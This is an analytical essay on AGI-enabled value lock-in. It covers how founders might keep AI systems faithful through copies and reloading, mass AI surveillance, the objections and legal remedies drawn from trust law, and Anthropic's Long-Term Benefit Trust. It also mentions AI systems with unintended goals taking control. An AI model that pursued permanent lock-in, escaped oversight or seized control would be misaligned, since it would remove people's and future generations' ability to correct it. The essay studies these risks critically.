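The founders' goals have to survive without corruption, and written instructions leave too much out. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new medical technology, and they did not record enough of their views for anyone to infer the answer. With AGI, founders could store a mind that answers such questions. It might be a digital copy of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had discussed many hard cases with the founders. The goal could be narrow, such as banning certain weapons, or it could be to do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted, which is the job Murphy and Hirsch proposed for an AI trustee.

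An institution can keep the stored mind intact mostly by making copies. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of damage in a given period, independently of the others. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of error falls to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. Repetition protects calculations in the same way, and the extra hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Keeping copies on several continents guards against earthquakes and fires.

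AI systems must then carry out the goals faithfully, even though they have to keep learning as the world changes and what they learn could alter their goals. For hard decisions, Finnveden and colleagues would start up fresh copies of the original system, which have had no chance to drift. Each copy would receive the facts in a different order, and the copies would then compare their conclusions. A system doing years of engineering research would need copies that had learned less to approve each new design. If some argument kept changing the copies' views, the institution could keep its systems from encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

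These safeguards protect the founders' mistakes as well as their values. A majority vote removes errors only if the copies err independently. If each of eleven copies misjudges a case 10 per cent of the time at random, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If all eleven misjudge the same tenth of cases, the vote will be wrong in all of them. A founder's bad reasoning would cause shared errors of this kind. Finnveden and colleagues accept that even an incoherent set of values could survive if the institution prevented philosophical progress.

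Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful than that goals could be stored or the institution defended. When they wrote, nobody knew how to reliably give an AI system chosen goals, and the problem was still unsolved in 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of five goals by which the company, a leading AI developer, measures itself. Founders who wanted lock-in would have an easier task than such a company, because they could use systems no cleverer than people, spend heavily on testing them, and ban any rival system that worked better. If the founders failed, Finnveden and colleagues think that AI systems with unintended goals would probably take control themselves, so ordinary politics would not return.

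The institution must also withstand accidents and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance each century of permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, a civilisation would have an even chance of lasting nearly 700,000 years. AI systems would be hardier than people, since they could run on nuclear power while dust blocked out the sun.

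Human opponents are a greater danger. The institution would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space. In the most extreme form of surveillance, a human-level AI would watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues quote a 2022 price of $10 an hour for a suitable set of chips. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output. They expect the price to fall steeply and think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough. Their main doubt is about hacking, which might do more damage in a world with a single centre of power.

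### Why earlier regimes did not last

No government has lasted anything like a million years. Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons for this and argue that AGI could remove each of them. Foreign enemies destroyed many regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have none. New technologies favoured new values, as when printing helped Protestantism to spread. Rivals would struggle to use new technology to overtake a group that already controlled nearly everything. Soldiers and officials deserted or overthrew their rulers, which faithful AI systems would not do.

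The evidence is mixed on how much death limits rulers' control. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would have held power for only four more years. Most presumably lost power in some other way before old age ended their rule, so a controller of AI who still had rivals would gain little from immortality alone.

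An institution would need an annual risk of failure of about 7 in 10 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. That is more than twenty thousand times smaller than the risk implied by the record of Ottoman cash waqfs. The risk could start higher, however, if founders first made the institution stable enough to last a few decades and then improved on that as they learned. If the risk were 10 per cent in the first century and halved in each century after that, the institution would have about an 81 per cent chance of never failing.

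### Constitutions, immortality and designed minds

The philosopher William MacAskill gave a similar account in a 2025 paper, which he summarised in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. Decision-makers would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it, and give the AGI the power to do so. They would keep copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check on later systems that had changed through learning. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, and treating their answers as final.

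Founders might not need such an institution. If medicine ended ageing, they could stay in charge themselves. Parents might choose their children's preferences, and most new minds would probably be AI systems whose values had been chosen by their makers. People could also alter their own minds, so a zealot might make his faith unshakeable. And if defence became permanently easier than attack, for instance between distant star systems, whoever held territory at the start could keep it. MacAskill is not very confident that these things will happen, but he thinks there is a more than one-in-three chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will begin within ten years.

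A founder who never dies does not exercise dead-hand control, so one common objection to it would not apply to him. Lam distrusted the dead as voters because they cannot learn and do not live with the results. An undying founder could do both, unless he were a zealot who had fixed his own beliefs. He would then be unable to learn, and would be as poor a guide to new circumstances as a will written centuries earlier.

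### Objections

The economist Robin Hanson answered an earlier version of the argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values. Software never dies, but programmers keep changing it and it still "rots". He also doubts that an AI system's values would be neatly separate from the rest of its thinking. He argues that immortality would not bring power, because many immortal institutions could compete with one another. One could impose its values everywhere only if a single AI raced far ahead of everyone else, which Hanson thinks unlikely.

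The comparison with firms and nations is not very strong, because their new members bring their own wishes, and nobody can restore a company to its condition in 1950 the way they could restore a program. The point about software is harder to answer, because a program that never changes becomes less useful as the world around it changes. Franklin's loan terms failed similarly when young men stopped serving apprenticeships. A founder's AI, reloaded after three centuries, would need a briefing on what it had missed, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its answer. Giving several copies different briefings would reduce this influence, but Finnveden and colleagues concede that this might not eliminate it.

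Hanson's doubt about a takeover matters most, since the argument for permanent values assumes dominance without explaining how anyone would get it. One reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would go on evolving through natural selection. If they had to compete for resources, those that adapted would probably do better than those that kept to their founders' terms. MacAskill would presumably answer that strong defences could let each institution keep what it had. Several founders' values might then become permanent. That would be less bleak than one founder's values ruling everywhere, but it would still bind everyone born later.

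### How the old brakes would work

The table compares an AI trustee subject to ordinary law with AI systems controlled by a dominant group. The comparison is an inference from trust history and the arguments about lock-in.

| Brake on the founder | AI trustee under ordinary law | AI controlled by a dominant group |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Weaker, because the system goes on giving the founder's answers | Weaker still, and gone if the founders stop ageing |
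| Trustee turnover | Weaker if human trustees must follow the system | Nearly gone, because AI systems do the work |
| Unclear instructions | Weaker, because the system always has an answer | Weaker, except where its copies disagree |
| Courts that refuse enforcement | Still effective | Gone if no court can stop the systems |
| Taxation and confiscation | Still effective | Gone if the group is the government or can resist it |

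Trustee turnover can harm an institution or improve it. Later managers of a Jerusalem soup kitchen for the poor let some of the city's richest families draw income from it, while later generations at Merton College admitted women. An AI system that regularly returned to its original state would prevent both kinds of change.

Unclear instructions have often let judges do something sensible. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if the copies of a founder's AI could not agree, the institution might choose a safe second-best option and avoid similar cases in future. It would then deal with the disagreement without giving any living person a say.

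Courts and tax collectors can restrain a founder only while some authority is stronger than the founder. Parliament could close the chantries in 1547 because no chantry could resist by force. In most trust law cases, the authority hardly had to use its strength, because the founder's plan depended on people who obeyed the court. If the judge had refused to enforce Dr Shapira's marriage clause, the executor would have paid Daniel. An institution whose AI systems held its property, guarded it and made its payments would not need a judge's help, and a judge who declared its charter void would have to find someone able to stop it. A law might still prevent founders from becoming strong enough to resist, but once founders had that strength, the law would bind them only if they chose to obey it.

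### Would controllers want permanence?

American demand for perpetual trusts rose sharply only once they saved tax, which suggests that most settlors were not mainly trying to control the future. If the people who control advanced AI have similar motives, most of them would not go to much trouble to make their values permanent.

There are good reasons to doubt the resemblance. A perpetual trust only extended control that settlors already had, whereas controllers of AI might have to choose between losing their influence within a few years and keeping it for life. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up technology and politics so much that leaders might need unusual stability just to survive to old age. Once they had that stability, they could extend it with little further effort. People with no great wish to rule for ever might then accept a permanent arrangement for the security it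 gave them, much as American settlors accepted perpetual trusts for the tax exemption. This parallel is an inference, but if it holds, the tax finding is much less reassuring.

Figures on trust business also reflect the combined choices of many rich families, but one determined group might be enough for lock-in. Some authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence. Others might have better motives, such as protecting individual freedom or permanently banning weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues add that rivals who distrusted each other could jointly build an AI system to enforce a compromise.

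The Murdoch family trust was a small compromise of this kind, but the family could still fight over it in court and settle the dispute with a buyout. An AI system designed to enforce a treaty between enemies might not allow lawsuits or buyouts.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could not change later. This may be the best reason for optimism, but Murdoch's case weakens it, because he agreed to irrevocable terms and later tried to escape them.

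### Remedies with legal precedents

Legal limits on founders include end dates, powers of amendment, outside review and caps on resources. Finnveden and colleagues support a form of amendment, and MacAskill has suggested something like a cap. Applying end dates and charity-style review to AI-enforced institutions is an inference from trust law.

A faithful AI system could be relied on to observe an end date. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe pursues its values until something outside stops it or those values require it to stop, so it would keep to a closing date as strictly as to any other term. A trust company, by contrast, keeps earning fees for as long as it can postpone closing. But the founders would have to choose the date, and those who most wanted control would be the least likely to set an early one.

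Founders leave later generations more choice when they include a power of amendment. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But later generations may not use this power, as when eldest sons resettled family estates that they could have helped to free. If founders could design the preferences of later generations, as MacAskill expects, they would know the result of a vote in advance even if everyone could take part.

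Founders who reload an original AI to inspect its successors are checking for loyalty to themselves. An outside reviewer would instead ask whether the founders' terms were still sensible, as a court does in a cy-près case, and would need the power to suspend the systems if the terms no longer made sense. Many of the methods that Finnveden and colleagues propose for verifying loyalty, such as simulated emergencies and tools for reading an AI system's internal computations, would be just as useful to an outsider. But outside review depends on the reviewer's independence, and reviewers can be captured, as the attorney general's office seems to have been in the Barnes case.

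Caps on resources matter most, because every other remedy fails once the founder is stronger than whoever enforces it. Crawford would cap the money in purpose trusts. In his 2022 book, MacAskill proposed international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. He acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", since the world would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that MacAskill did not consider the risk that a central power able to regulate competition this way might itself freeze the world's values.

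Hanson is right about a regulator that is permanent or follows a fixed charter. The danger is smaller if voters can replace the people in charge. Parliament restricted wills like Thellusson's in 1800, and a later Parliament was free to relax the restriction in 2009. But the same flexibility could let interest groups get a cap removed, as happened to the rule against perpetuities in much of America.

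### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A purpose trust already helps govern Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, which created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Lawyers who helped design the trust explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful. The founders are alive, so the trust is not yet a case of dead-hand control, but the company has planned for their departure.

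The trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public. This stock carries no right to profits and no vote on general shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on those matters and in the election of the other directors. Anthropic is offering only one of the five classes of common stock set out in the filing, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

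Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The short terms allow frequent turnover, but trustees may pick successors who think as they do.

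The rules for changing the trust have been harder to establish. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on unclear terms. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported that the corporate charter then in force allowed the trust's stock to become ordinary shares only if the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholder consented. The trust agreement, which might have contained other ways to end the trust, was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, complained of the same secrecy four days before the filing.

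In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Employees have their own class of stock, which lets them vote only on limited matters. After most of the founders have left and their special stock no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the trust's stock passed to someone outside the trust. The company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility".

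This arrangement binds the future more loosely than a dynasty trust does. Its purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, is broad enough to survive almost any change in the technology. Pennell and Weisbord's paradox applies here because such a broad purpose leaves the important decisions to trustees and directors whom the founders may never meet. The trust is therefore unlikely to lock in the founders' detailed views. It may also be a weak restraint on the company as long as the founders and employees can overrule it.

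A trust for humanity's benefit is also hard to enforce, because it has no beneficiary like Joan who could sue the trustees. The company's annual public benefit report ends with commentary from the trust, which gives outsiders some information but no power to act on it.

Legal powers may also be weaker in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he was back four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the authority to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff. Employees might use the same power against a chief executive in future. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If a developer succeeds at this and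 needs far fewer people, its employees could lose the power that came from being able to walk out, even if they keep every vote they have now.
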